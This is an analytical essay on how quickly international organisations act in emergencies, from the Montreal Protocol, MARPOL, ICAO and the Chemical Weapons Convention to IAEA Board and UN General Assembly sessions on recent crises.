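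Kreuder-Sonnen's third case is the euro crisis. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, known together as the Troika, set conditions for rescue loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. The conditions covered health care, education and labour law, and a 2015 agreement let the lenders review Greek economic legislation before it passed. The governments needed the money so badly that they could hardly refuse. In 2011 the EU's member states also agreed to amend its treaties to allow a permanent rescue fund with strict conditions.

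According to Kreuder-Sonnen, such powers persist partly because an organisation usually needs at least the tacit consent of its strongest members to gain them. Those states have reason to keep powers that serve them, and rules requiring large majorities help them block repeal. International courts are too weak to undo much, and each use of the powers sets a precedent for the next. He presents this as a tendency because he chose his cases to show that it occurs in very different organisations, not to measure how often it does.

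*International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, in E-International Relations, summarises his later book, which examines cases in which organisations had to give up some of their new powers. After 2001 the Security Council blacklisted terrorism suspects and had their assets frozen, without giving them any way to appeal. As fear of terrorism receded, critics found it easier to argue that the harm to individuals was out of proportion to the danger. The EU's highest court ruled against the EU measures enforcing the sanctions in 2008, and the Security Council eventually accepted limits. Resolution 1373, by contrast, interfered mainly with the rights of states, and objections to it gained less support.

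WHO also accepted limits after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Its declaration had triggered governments' advance contracts to buy drugs, and the disease proved relatively mild. Critics accused WHO of secrecy and of being too close to the pharmaceutical industry, so it adopted new rules on conflicts of interest.

Vabulas (2020), reviewing Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), questions whether lasting emergency powers are necessarily a problem, since they may be reforms that the crisis showed to be necessary. She also points out that the public often wants international organisations to do more in emergencies, and that their failures to act deserve as much study as their overreach.

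The SARS case fits her first objection well. Governments negotiated the new Regulations openly and adopted them in an assembly where every member had a vote. Resolution 1373 is more troubling because fifteen states made the rules for everyone, and the wider membership never had to approve them.

### Expiry dates, confirmation and review

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* discusses containing emergency powers through institutions. One simple method is to set an expiry date. Resolution 1373 has none, so ending it would take a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. If it had expired after a year, any of them could have vetoed its renewal. With an expiry date, therefore, those who want to keep the power have to gather the votes.

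The IMF used this method in the pandemic. Under its *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund’s Emergency Financing* (2020), adopted on 6 April, the Board would generally consider urgent loans within five business days of receiving the papers. The arrangement was set to last three months, though the Board could end it early, and the Board had to decide before it expired whether to renew it. On 1 July the Board renewed it until 5 October.

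An expiry date is a weaker limit if governments replace the temporary measure with a permanent one. In 2010 euro-area states created a temporary rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility. By 2012 they had set up a permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism. But national parliaments had to approve that change, which gave it legitimacy that a quiet extension would have lacked.

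Expiry can also end a measure that most members want. A panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council had to renew each year. In March 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate ended on 30 April. A rule that lets a simple majority extend a power for a short, fixed period would guard against this, though it would make repeated extensions easier.

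Another safeguard is to make a measure interim, so that it lapses unless a council confirms it. Some draft AI treaties would let officials take such measures for thirty days. Confirmation works best for measures that a council can undo, such as a temporary ban. A later vote can't reverse all the effects of paying out billions of euros in loans or publishing a travel warning. The council may also consist largely of the states that gained from the original decision.

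Courts face similar pressure when they review a measure during a crisis. In 2012, during the euro crisis, an Irish member of parliament challenged the permanent rescue fund. The EU's highest court upheld the fund, partly by appealing to the financial stability of the euro area. Kreuder-Sonnen sees this as deference to governments under strain, but the court may simply have found the governments' legal arguments convincing.

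An organisation's own reviews can come quickly but miss important problems. The IMF's *Greece* (2010), its follow-up review under the emergency procedure, found that the country had made a strong start but that inflation was too high and the banks were short of cash. Three years later, the IMF acknowledged in an evaluation that the programme had notable failures, including a much deeper recession than expected.

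The Greek loan also changed the IMF's rules. Very large loans had required a high probability that the borrower's debt was sustainable, a test that Greece could not clearly meet. On the day it approved the loan, the Board created an exception for crises that might spread to other countries. The exception was not limited to Greece and had no expiry date. The Board removed it in January 2016, more than five years later.

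A slow review can leave a temporary measure against a person in place for more than a decade. The Security Council blacklisted Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. He won his case in the EU's highest court in 2008, but the Council kept him on its list until October 2012.

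## Changing technical rules between crises

An emergency procedure usually produces a single decision, such as a loan, a warning or an inspection. Changing a binding rule takes much longer, even for a body that can meet in two days, because a vote to adopt a rule does not normally give it legal force. Governments often have to ratify (formally accept) the change first, generally with their parliaments' approval. The amendment adding four seats to ICAO's Council is an extreme example. ICAO's Assembly adopted it in October 2016, but it needed 128 ratifications and came into force only in June 2026.

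When the response to a danger is a new rule, the formula for response time therefore needs another term. If E is the time between adoption and legal effect:

T = D + R + N + V + E + I

E begins only after the vote, so more frequent meetings can't shorten it. Treaty drafters have shortened it by letting a majority bind everyone or by treating a government's silence as consent.

### Adjustments to the ozone treaty

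The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adopt an "adjustment" to tighten controls on a substance the treaty already lists, for example by bringing forward the date for ending production. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

A proposed adjustment must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other parties. An amendment agreed in 1990 introduced this condition. The original text of Article 2(9), as reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. An adjustment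 binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, sends formal notice, unless the parties set another date.

The parties adopted adjustments and an amendment together at several meetings, and the table compares the two procedures at three of them. The adjustment dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997).

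| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Time from adoption | Amendment in force | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months | 10 August 1992 | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months | 14 June 1994 | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 9 months | 10 November 1999 | 26 months |

The amendments took roughly two to three times as long, although each needed only 20 ratifications. Their content may explain some of that difference. The London amendment, for instance, set up a fund to help developing countries, and some parliaments would have wanted to examine the fund under any procedure.

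The adjustments also took longer to take effect than the six months in the treaty. The parties adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Counting back six months puts the formal notice at 5 February, about two months after the vote.

The meeting schedule adds more time before the vote. The parties meet once a year, so a proposal waits an average of six months for a meeting, and the deadline for circulating it adds another six. Adopted changes take about eight months to gain legal effect, which brings the whole process to around 20 months. A second annual meeting would save an average of three months. Abolishing the circulation deadline would save six, but governments would have less time to study proposals that could bind them against their will.

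### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. The IMO adopted several sets between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to come into force. In the early 1970s governments switched to tacit acceptance for technical rules, which means an amendment takes effect unless enough parties object.

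MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, uses the same method to amend its annexes. According to an IMO question-and-answer page, two-thirds of the parties voting, not counting abstentions, must first adopt the amendment. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if one-third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months later for every party except those that objected. An amendment therefore takes at least 16 months from adoption to come into force.

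Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution, has 108 parties, so it takes 36 objections to stop an amendment. Far fewer states could stop one under the tonnage test, because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet and would need only a few other states to join them.

When the parties adopt an amendment to an annex, they can choose to require explicit acceptance instead of tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of them, or 72, must then formally accept it, and their fleets must make up at least half of world tonnage. If 60 parties accept an amendment, 20 with small fleets object and 28 do nothing, it comes into force under tacit acceptance, but under explicit acceptance it is 12 parties short and may stay that way for years.

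Tacit acceptance works best for rules that few governments oppose. At a session that ended on 1 May 2026, the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted stricter limits on exhaust from ships in the North-East Atlantic. According to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026), the new emission control area comes into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months later, and its limits take effect 12 months after that. Even an uncontroversial rule under a fast procedure can take more than two years to change what ships burn, though shipowners benefit from knowing the date from the start.

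### Aviation standards and national differences

ICAO's Council can adopt or amend the technical standards in the annexes to the Chicago Convention by a vote of two-thirds of its members (27 votes in a Council of 40). The Council then sends the text to all member states. The change takes effect within three months, or later if the Council decides, unless a majority of them (97 of 193) registers disapproval. That majority is much harder to assemble than the one-third that can stop a MARPOL amendment.

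A state that cannot or will not follow a standard can notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, instead of blocking the standard for everyone else. The Council then informs the other members. If a standard is amended, the state must give notice within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. States don't need ICAO's permission to differ, but they have reason to keep the differences small, because under the convention other countries are obliged to recognise a state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if its requirements meet the minimum standards.

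This system's weakness is that the same standard can mean different things in different countries. The system also relies on governments to report honestly where their rules differ from the standard, and if a state doesn't, foreign airlines will misunderstand its rules.

ICAO also keeps some details in technical instructions, which the Council can change more quickly than the annexes. On 22 February 2016, the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the risk of fire. The ban took effect on 1 April, 39 days later.

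| Procedure | Vote needed | What can stop the rule after the vote | Time to legal effect | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups of countries | Nothing | Normally 6 months from formal notice | All parties |
| MARPOL annex amendment, tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of parties voting | Objections from one-third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | At least 16 months | All parties except objectors |
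| ICAO standard | Two-thirds of the Council | Disapproval by a majority of member states | Up to 3 months, unless the Council allows longer | All members, apart from the differences they notify |

### The Novichok listing

On 4 March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed a woman. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the attack already violated it, as Chemistry World points out. But Novichoks were not in the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and the OPCW monitors. Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls, is part of an annex.

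Article XV of the convention lets parties change the schedules quickly. Any party can propose a change. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the OPCW's council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, the next session of the Conference decides the proposal as a matter of substance, so a two-thirds majority is enough. The change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of approval.

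Amending the main text is far harder. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment at a special conference, no party may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, could have blocked such an amendment on its own.

On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichoks. The dates in the table come mainly from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which is the decision itself, and its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The date of Russia's objection comes from the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports for a network of non-governmental groups.

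| Stage | Dates | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack to proposal | 4 March to 16 October 2018 | 226 | 7.4 |
| Proposal to council recommendation | 16 October 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 90 | 3.0 |
| Recommendation to Russia's objection | 14 January to 9 April 2019 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Objection to adoption by the Conference | 9 April to 27 November 2019 | 232 | 7.6 |
| Adoption to formal notice | 27 November to 10 December 2019 | 13 | 0.4 |
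| Notice to legal effect | 10 December 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 180 | 5.9 |
| Total | | 826 | 27.1 |

At most 7.6 of the 27 months were due to the meeting calendar. Article XV refers to the "next session" of the Conference, without specifying a regular one, so states could apparently have made the decision at a special session. If they had requested one on the day Russia objected, it would have had to open within 30 days, saving about six and a half months. They had held a special session the previous June to give the OPCW the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks.

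An earlier session might have been more divisive, though, because in May the Western proposal would probably have needed a vote. Russia had also proposed listing five families of chemicals, and many delegations doubted that the fifth belonged in Schedule 1. The council voted down the Russian proposal in February 2019, and Burundi objected to that decision the same day Russia objected to the Western proposal. Russia later revised the disputed part, which the United States and the United Kingdom welcomed. In November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its own proposal.

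If nobody had objected, the proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019 and taken effect in about October, eight months earlier than it did. OPCW experts had confirmed the identity of the poison by 12 April 2018, but no government proposed listing it for another six months, although governments did not need a meeting to do so. That delay was almost as long as the wait for the Conference.

### The IMO's net-zero rules

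Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050, using a technical and an economic measure. The resulting Net-Zero Framework would require large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel. Owners of ships that missed the targets could make up the difference by paying into a new fund, which would reward cleaner ships and support developing countries.

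The Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft framework in April 2025 and planned to adopt it in October as an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI. With tacit acceptance, it could have come into force in 2027. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, describes how that plan failed. The United States had not attended the April meeting, and many other states had abstained. Over the summer, the United States campaigned against the framework and threatened its supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, according to Bloomberg (2025).

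At the October session the United States proposed explicit acceptance. This would have slowed the framework down, but the text contained fixed dates based on a 16-month wait, including a first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028. BIMCO warned that some requirements might have become retroactive if enough acceptances arrived late. The committee never voted on the question because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year.

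The motion to adjourn passed by 57 votes to 49, according to *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) by DNV, a company that certifies ships. Opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn, while supporters would have needed two-thirds to adopt the framework. If the same states had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have received 46% of the vote. This comparison is rough because some governments that wanted more time may have supported the rules, and only parties to Annex VI could have voted on them.

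Tacit acceptance did not help at this stage, because it shortens the wait after adoption (E), not deliberation (V). It may even have made deliberation harder. A government that expects to ratify a rule later can vote for it and leave the decision to its parliament, but under tacit acceptance an adopted rule takes effect after a set period unless enough governments object.

The committee planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December 2026. A working group met the week before but did not agree on a text, and several delegations argued that Annex VI could not cover mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The committee used the day for its regular session instead. That session ended with a three-page outline and no legal text, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions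 Set for 2027* (2026) reports. The United States again led the opposition, alongside Saudi Arabia and other oil producers.

According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline is weaker than the framework in several ways. It replaces two tiers of emission targets with a single tier that would split later, at a date not yet agreed. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in green shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga complained that the text put off the major disputes until the next session. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divisive decision could complicate later work on guidelines and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory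 certainty*).

Under the outline, the rules would come into force in 2029, and ships would start to comply on 1 January 2030. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* reports that the committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and a longer one on 11–14 October, and could then resume the adjourned session on 15 October. The schedule is tight because MARPOL requires the secretariat to circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before the parties consider it. If the committee approved a text on 8 April, the six months would end on 8 October, three days before the autumn session. If the amendment were then adopted on 15 October, the rules could come into force in mid-February 2029 at the earliest.

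The text was delayed because delegates disagreed about whether ships should have to pay for their emissions. They had many chances to reach agreement, since the committee held two regular sessions in 2026 and working groups met in September and November.

### Which rules suit a fast procedure

Fast procedures work best for a rule that is in an annex, consists mainly of numbers or lists, and applies a principle that governments have already accepted. An ozone adjustment meets all three conditions. Once states have agreed to phase out a chemical, moving the deadline is a limited decision that scientific evidence can inform. A computing threshold in an AI treaty could have the same form.

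Not every rule in a treaty's annexes can be changed quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves its quick procedure for administrative and technical matters, and it excludes some parts of the annexes altogether, including the detailed rules on challenge inspections. Changing a time limit in those rules by a few hours would only alter a number, but it could determine whether a government has time to hide evidence.

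The net-zero framework was in an annex and full of numbers, so the argument was about whether governments had accepted the principle. Supporters could point to the 2023 strategy, which called for an economic measure, and to advice from the IMO's legal staff that the parties could choose to include one in MARPOL. Opponents replied that the strategy had not specified what the measure would be. In a 2026 submission, the United States called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission*.

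The American objection has some force, because parliaments usually expect to approve measures like a new international fund that collects large sums from private companies. A state could object and stay outside the rules, but its ships could still face them in foreign ports, because MARPOL requires parties to treat visiting ships from non-parties no more favourably than others. However, every party accepted the tacit procedure when it joined. If large states can demand explicit acceptance whenever they dislike a rule, shipowners can no longer rely on the dates that make the procedure useful.

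Combining a disputed change with routine ones can delay both. In October 2025, the North-East Atlantic emission limits and two other minor amendments were in the same package as the net-zero framework, and all of them stalled when the committee adjourned. The committee adopted the emission limits separately at its spring 2026 session, more than six months later, although they had little opposition.

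## Whether more meetings bring faster decisions

Governments met repeatedly over the net-zero rules for shipping without agreeing on them, and emergency meetings can also fail to produce quick decisions. The IAEA's Board met three days after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and again the day after the United States joined the bombing, but neither meeting adopted a resolution. The ICAO Council met four days after Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk in May 2021, then took almost 14 months to condemn the diversion.

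A test of whether meetings make a body responsive has to measure separately how soon the body meets, how soon it decides and whether the decision changes anything. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) similarly separates the time an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and implement them. It also accounts for how precise and binding the measures are.

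### The IAEA Board and the attacks on Iran

The Board was already in session when Israel attacked Iran on Friday 13 June 2025. Its regular June session had opened that Monday, and on Thursday the Board adopted a resolution on Iran's safeguards obligations. Australia's governor recalled the following week that the resolution had found Iran in breach of those obligations (Biggs (2025), in *IAEA Board of Governors Statement*). The Board therefore did not have to wait for a meeting, and the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported to it on the day of the attack.

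Iran wanted a separate session on the strikes but had no seat on the Board. Russia, China and Venezuela supported its request, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog's board to meet over Israel's Iran strikes, diplomats say* (2025), though diplomats disagreed about which of the three had asked first. According to the IAEA's official notice (2025), Russia requested the session. It opened at 10:00 on Monday 16 June, after close to the 72 hours' notice that the rules normally require.

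Grossi told the governors that the attack had destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged four buildings at Esfahan. He said radiation outside both sites was normal (IAEA, 2025). Iran had hoped for a resolution condemning Israel but sought a broader statement instead because the draft lacked a majority, according to diplomats cited in *IAEA holds urgent session over Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities* (Arab Times, 2025).

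Early on Sunday 22 June, the United States bombed Natanz, Esfahan and Fordow. This time Grossi himself called a Board meeting for the next day (IAEA, *Update on Developments in Iran (4)*, 2025). The Board could meet that soon only if its chair waived the normal notice period. At the meeting on 23 June, the American delegation defended the strikes as a way to end Iran's enrichment capacity (United States, 2025). Italy called for a return to negotiations (Permanent Mission of Italy in Vienna, 2025).

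The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on Saturday 28 February 2026. Russia requested a session of the IAEA Board that day, and the Board met on Monday 2 March, as AFP's *UN nuclear agency holds special meeting on Iran* (2026) reported. A regular session was due to open later that Monday, so the Board met only a few hours earlier than it would have without the request.

The governors met before they had an agreed account of what had happened. Grossi told them that the IAEA had no indication of damage to any nuclear installation in Iran, but Iran's ambassador said the attackers had struck the enrichment site at Natanz (Najafi (2026), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*). He also blamed the new attacks partly on the failure of the Board and the Security Council to act in June 2025.

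| Attack | Board session | What led to it | Time since the attack | Resolution on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | 13 June, regular | Already under way | Same day | None |
| 13 June 2025 | 16 June, special | Russia's request, after Iran's | 3 days | None |
| 22 June 2025 | 23 June, special | Director General | 1 day | None |
| 28 February 2026 | 2 March, special | Russia's request, after Iran's | 2 days | None |
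| 28 February 2026 | From 2 March, regular | Calendar | 2 days | None |

Some of the evidence for the last column comes from Iran. In June 2026 its mission in Vienna complained that the Board was "not even able to express a simple concern" over the attacks, according to Dawn's *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities* (2026). If the Board had adopted even a mild text, Iran would have had good reason to cite it.

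### The resolutions the Board did adopt

The Board could still act on some matters concerning Iran. After the June 2025 strikes, it adopted at least three resolutions on Iran's duty to account for its nuclear material, all at regular sessions.

| Date | Votes in favour | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Urged Iran to comply fully and to provide information about its enriched uranium |
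| 10 June 2026 | 21 | Demanded information and access for inspectors |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | Reported Iran to the UN Security Council |

Russia, China and Niger voted against all three resolutions. The November resolution came 160 days after the first Israeli strikes. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored it. Any Board member can call a meeting on 72 hours' notice, so supporters of a resolution did not have to wait that long for a meeting.

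The sponsors probably spent much of the 160 days gathering evidence and votes. Regular sessions also suited them because the secretariat issues its reports on Iran shortly beforehand. One report was dated 12 November 2025, a week before that month's session, and another was dated 1 September 2026.

The same 35 states sat on the Board for all three votes, because its membership changes only after the General Conference each September. Support still grew by four votes in ten months. Delegates may have persuaded one another, but Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors is at least as likely to explain the increase. The three texts also differed, so some governments may have based their votes on the wording.

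The resolutions had little visible effect in Iran. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. In March 2026 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months (IAEA, 2026). By June the gap was almost a year, and the agency had lost track of material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). Iran was still refusing access in September, although the Board had met about ten times since the strikes.

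Reporting Iran to the Security Council could in principle lead to binding measures. The Board also reported Iran in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it did not. But Russia and China, which can veto Council action, condemned the Board's 2026 resolution, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely.

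States tend to call special sessions of the Board over the disputes that divide them most, such as the one over Iran, so a low rate of agreement at these sessions doesn't show that meeting quickly is useless. The special sessions in June 2025 gave every governor a chance to question Grossi about the same set of facts. The technical response had already started by then, as the IAEA's emergency centre had been working around the clock since the first attack. Grossi said it could respond to a nuclear emergency within an hour.

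Some urgent diplomacy also took place without a meeting. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded site (IAEA, 2025). A Board meeting would probably not have produced a faster answer, and it could not have made Iran comply.

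### The drone strike at Barakah

The rules let the Board meet within a day, but they don't guarantee that anyone will use them. On 17 May 2026 a drone hit an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates and cut off-site power to one of its reactors. Operators ran emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours until off-site power returned. According to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026), this was the first known case of a military attack cutting off-site power to an operating commercial reactor.

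On 5 June, 19 days after the attack, the Board met to discuss it at the request of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. Grossi had already visited the plant that week. Arab News reported his briefing and a statement from Iran, but no resolution.

The Security Council was quicker, even though its permanent members can veto resolutions. It met on 19 May and condemned the strike on 26 May, nine days after it happened. Emirati officials said the drones had come from Iraq, but nobody had independently established who launched them. This uncertainty probably made the text easier to accept, because no government had to condemn itself or an ally by name. The plant's outside power had been restored about a day before the Council first met.

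### Emergency special sessions of the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly had held eleven emergency special sessions by early 2026, the first in 1956. The tenth and eleventh remain open. The tenth, on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, began in April 1997. By June 2025 the Assembly had resumed that session 23 times and adopted 27 resolutions in it, though the session did not meet between January 2009 and December 2017.

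The eleventh session shows how quickly the Assembly can act when most governments already agree. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the session opened on 28 February. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, with 141 of its 193 members in favour.

Meeting quickly did not make Russia comply, because the Assembly could only recommend that it withdraw. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine when the session resumed on the fourth anniversary of the invasion. The Assembly had more effect within the UN, when it suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council on 7 April 2022 in the same emergency session.

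The United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session* lists nine rounds of meetings up to February 2026, which produced ten resolutions. Five rounds took place in 2022, and the others in February 2023, February 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. All three February rounds fell on or just before an anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine and Latvia requested the 2026 meeting on 18 February, and it took place on 24 February (United Nations). The session has become partly a way to restate positions on a chosen date, which may help maintain support for Ukraine but is different from responding to an emergency.

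An emergency session can have a large effect when powerful states want it to. In autumn 1956, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council. The General Assembly opened its first emergency special session on 1 November, called for a ceasefire the next day, and set up a UN force to supervise it on 5 November. Britain and France stopped fighting within about two days, under heavy financial pressure from the United States.

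The second emergency special session opened on 4 November 1956, while the first was still under way. Soviet troops had entered Budapest that day to crush the Hungarian uprising. The Assembly called on them to leave, but the Soviet Union ignored the demand. The Assembly dealt with both crises in the same week and under the same rules, so neither timing nor procedure can explain why they ended so differently. The outcomes differed mainly because the United States was willing and able to pressure its allies, but would not risk war with the Soviet Union over Hungary.

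### The ICAO Council and the diversion to Minsk

The ICAO Council's response to the diversion of the Ryanair flight on 23 May 2021 was delayed for a different reason. The Council met on 27 May and asked the secretariat to investigate. But according to ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation Report*, the team of experts in security, aircraft operations, air navigation and law had to rely on the information governments would give them.

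| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion to first Council meeting | 23 to 27 May 2021 | 4 |
| First meeting to release of the investigators' report | 27 May 2021 to 17 January 2022 | 235 |
| Report to Council discussion | 17 to 31 January 2022 | 14 |
| Discussion to final decision | 31 January to 18 July 2022 | 168 |
| Total | | 421 |

In January the Council expressed concern about gaps in the information from Belarus (ICAO, 2022). The investigators later obtained an interview with the Minsk air traffic controller who had handled the flight, along with audio recordings. With this evidence, the Council concluded in July that the bomb threat used to divert the aircraft was deliberately false, and it condemned the Belarusian government for an act of unlawful interference (ICAO, 2022).

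The Council discussed the report 14 days after its release. Meeting on the day of release would have shortened the process by only about 3%. The Council could in principle have reached a verdict earlier, but the verdict would have rested on weaker evidence, and Belarus could have dismissed it more easily.

The Council also reported the breach to the ICAO Assembly, which adopted a resolution condemning Belarus at its regular session in autumn 2022, as TravelDailyNews reported. Other governments had acted on their own well before then. The European Union banned Belarusian airlines from its airspace on 4 June 2021, 12 days after the diversion. Belarus later asked the ICAO Council to review such restrictions, and the Council took up the request on the same day it discussed the investigators' report (ICAO, 2022).

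### Time to meet and time to decide

Across these cases, a quick first meeting was a poor guide to a quick decision.

| Event | Body | Days to first meeting | Days to first decision on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli strikes on Iran, June 2025 | IAEA Board | 0 | None by September 2026 |
| Strike on Barakah, May 2026 | UN Security Council | 2 | 9 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | UN General Assembly | 4 | 6 |
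| Diversion to Minsk, May 2021 | ICAO Council | 4 | 421 |
| Strike on Barakah, May 2026 | IAEA Board | 19 | None reported |

The table shows that a quick meeting doesn't guarantee a quick decision. One member's request is enough to convene the IAEA Board, but the Board adopted no known resolution on either event. The General Assembly has by far the most members and reached a decision soonest. Five hand-picked rows can't establish a statistical relationship, however. The decisions also differ in kind, since condemning an invasion in progress takes less investigation than finding out who knew that a bomb threat was false.

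### Hardt's study of response times

The political scientist Heidi Hardt gathered more systematic evidence for her book *Time to React*. She compiled data on 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009 by the African Union, the European Union, the OSCE and the Organization of American States. She measured how long each operation took to start on the ground after the host government or the UN called for intervention. She also interviewed 50 ambassadors to these organisations.

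Of the four organizations, the African Union was the fastest, taking 3.8 months on average, and the European Union was the slowest, at 6 months, according to The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014). The EU had the most money and military capacity, so a lack of resources can't easily explain its slowness. Hardt argues that African Union ambassadors knew one another better and had more room to bargain off the record, in corridors and over dinner, while the EU's ambassadors spent their time in long, formal meetings.

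The EU's ambassadors also met more often. Their Political and Security Committee normally meets twice a week, whereas the African Union's Peace and Security Council must meet at ambassador level at least twice a month. If frequent formal meetings were the main cause of fast decisions, the EU should have decided faster.

However, this is a correlation, and the 61 operations came from only four organisations, so there are just four institutional cultures to compare. Those organisations differ in many other ways. For example, 15 states sit on the African Union's Peace and Security Council, while every EU member sits on the Political and Security Committee. A smaller group may find it easier to agree.

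The causation could also run the other way, since settling several crises together may make ambassadors friends. Diplomats usually change posts every few years, so many of those Hardt interviewed had probably not taken part in the earlier decisions.

The Global Observatory's reviewer, Michael Snyder, points out that Hardt did not control for the type of operation, even though sending a handful of civilian advisers is an easier decision than sending a large armed force. He also questions whether faster is always better, since troops who arrive quickly without enough rifles may achieve less than a better-equipped force that arrives later.

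Researchers have not established how much meeting frequency itself affects the speed of decisions. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* notes a lack of effective tools for comparing how fast organisations respond, and demonstrates its own method on a single case, the 2014 Ebola outbreak. A convincing test would need many emergencies of similar difficulty, handled by bodies that meet more or less often but have similar voting rules and members. Even then, bodies that expect more emergencies may choose to meet more often, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect.

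### The costs of meeting often

Every extra meeting takes time from other work, and small delegations have the least to spare. A large embassy in Vienna can assign a team to the IAEA, while a small one may have two or three diplomats for all the international organisations in the city. Those diplomats also need instructions from their foreign ministry, which may have only one official who follows nuclear affairs. If these states attend without instructions, or stay away, more meetings can shift influence to the governments with the most staff.

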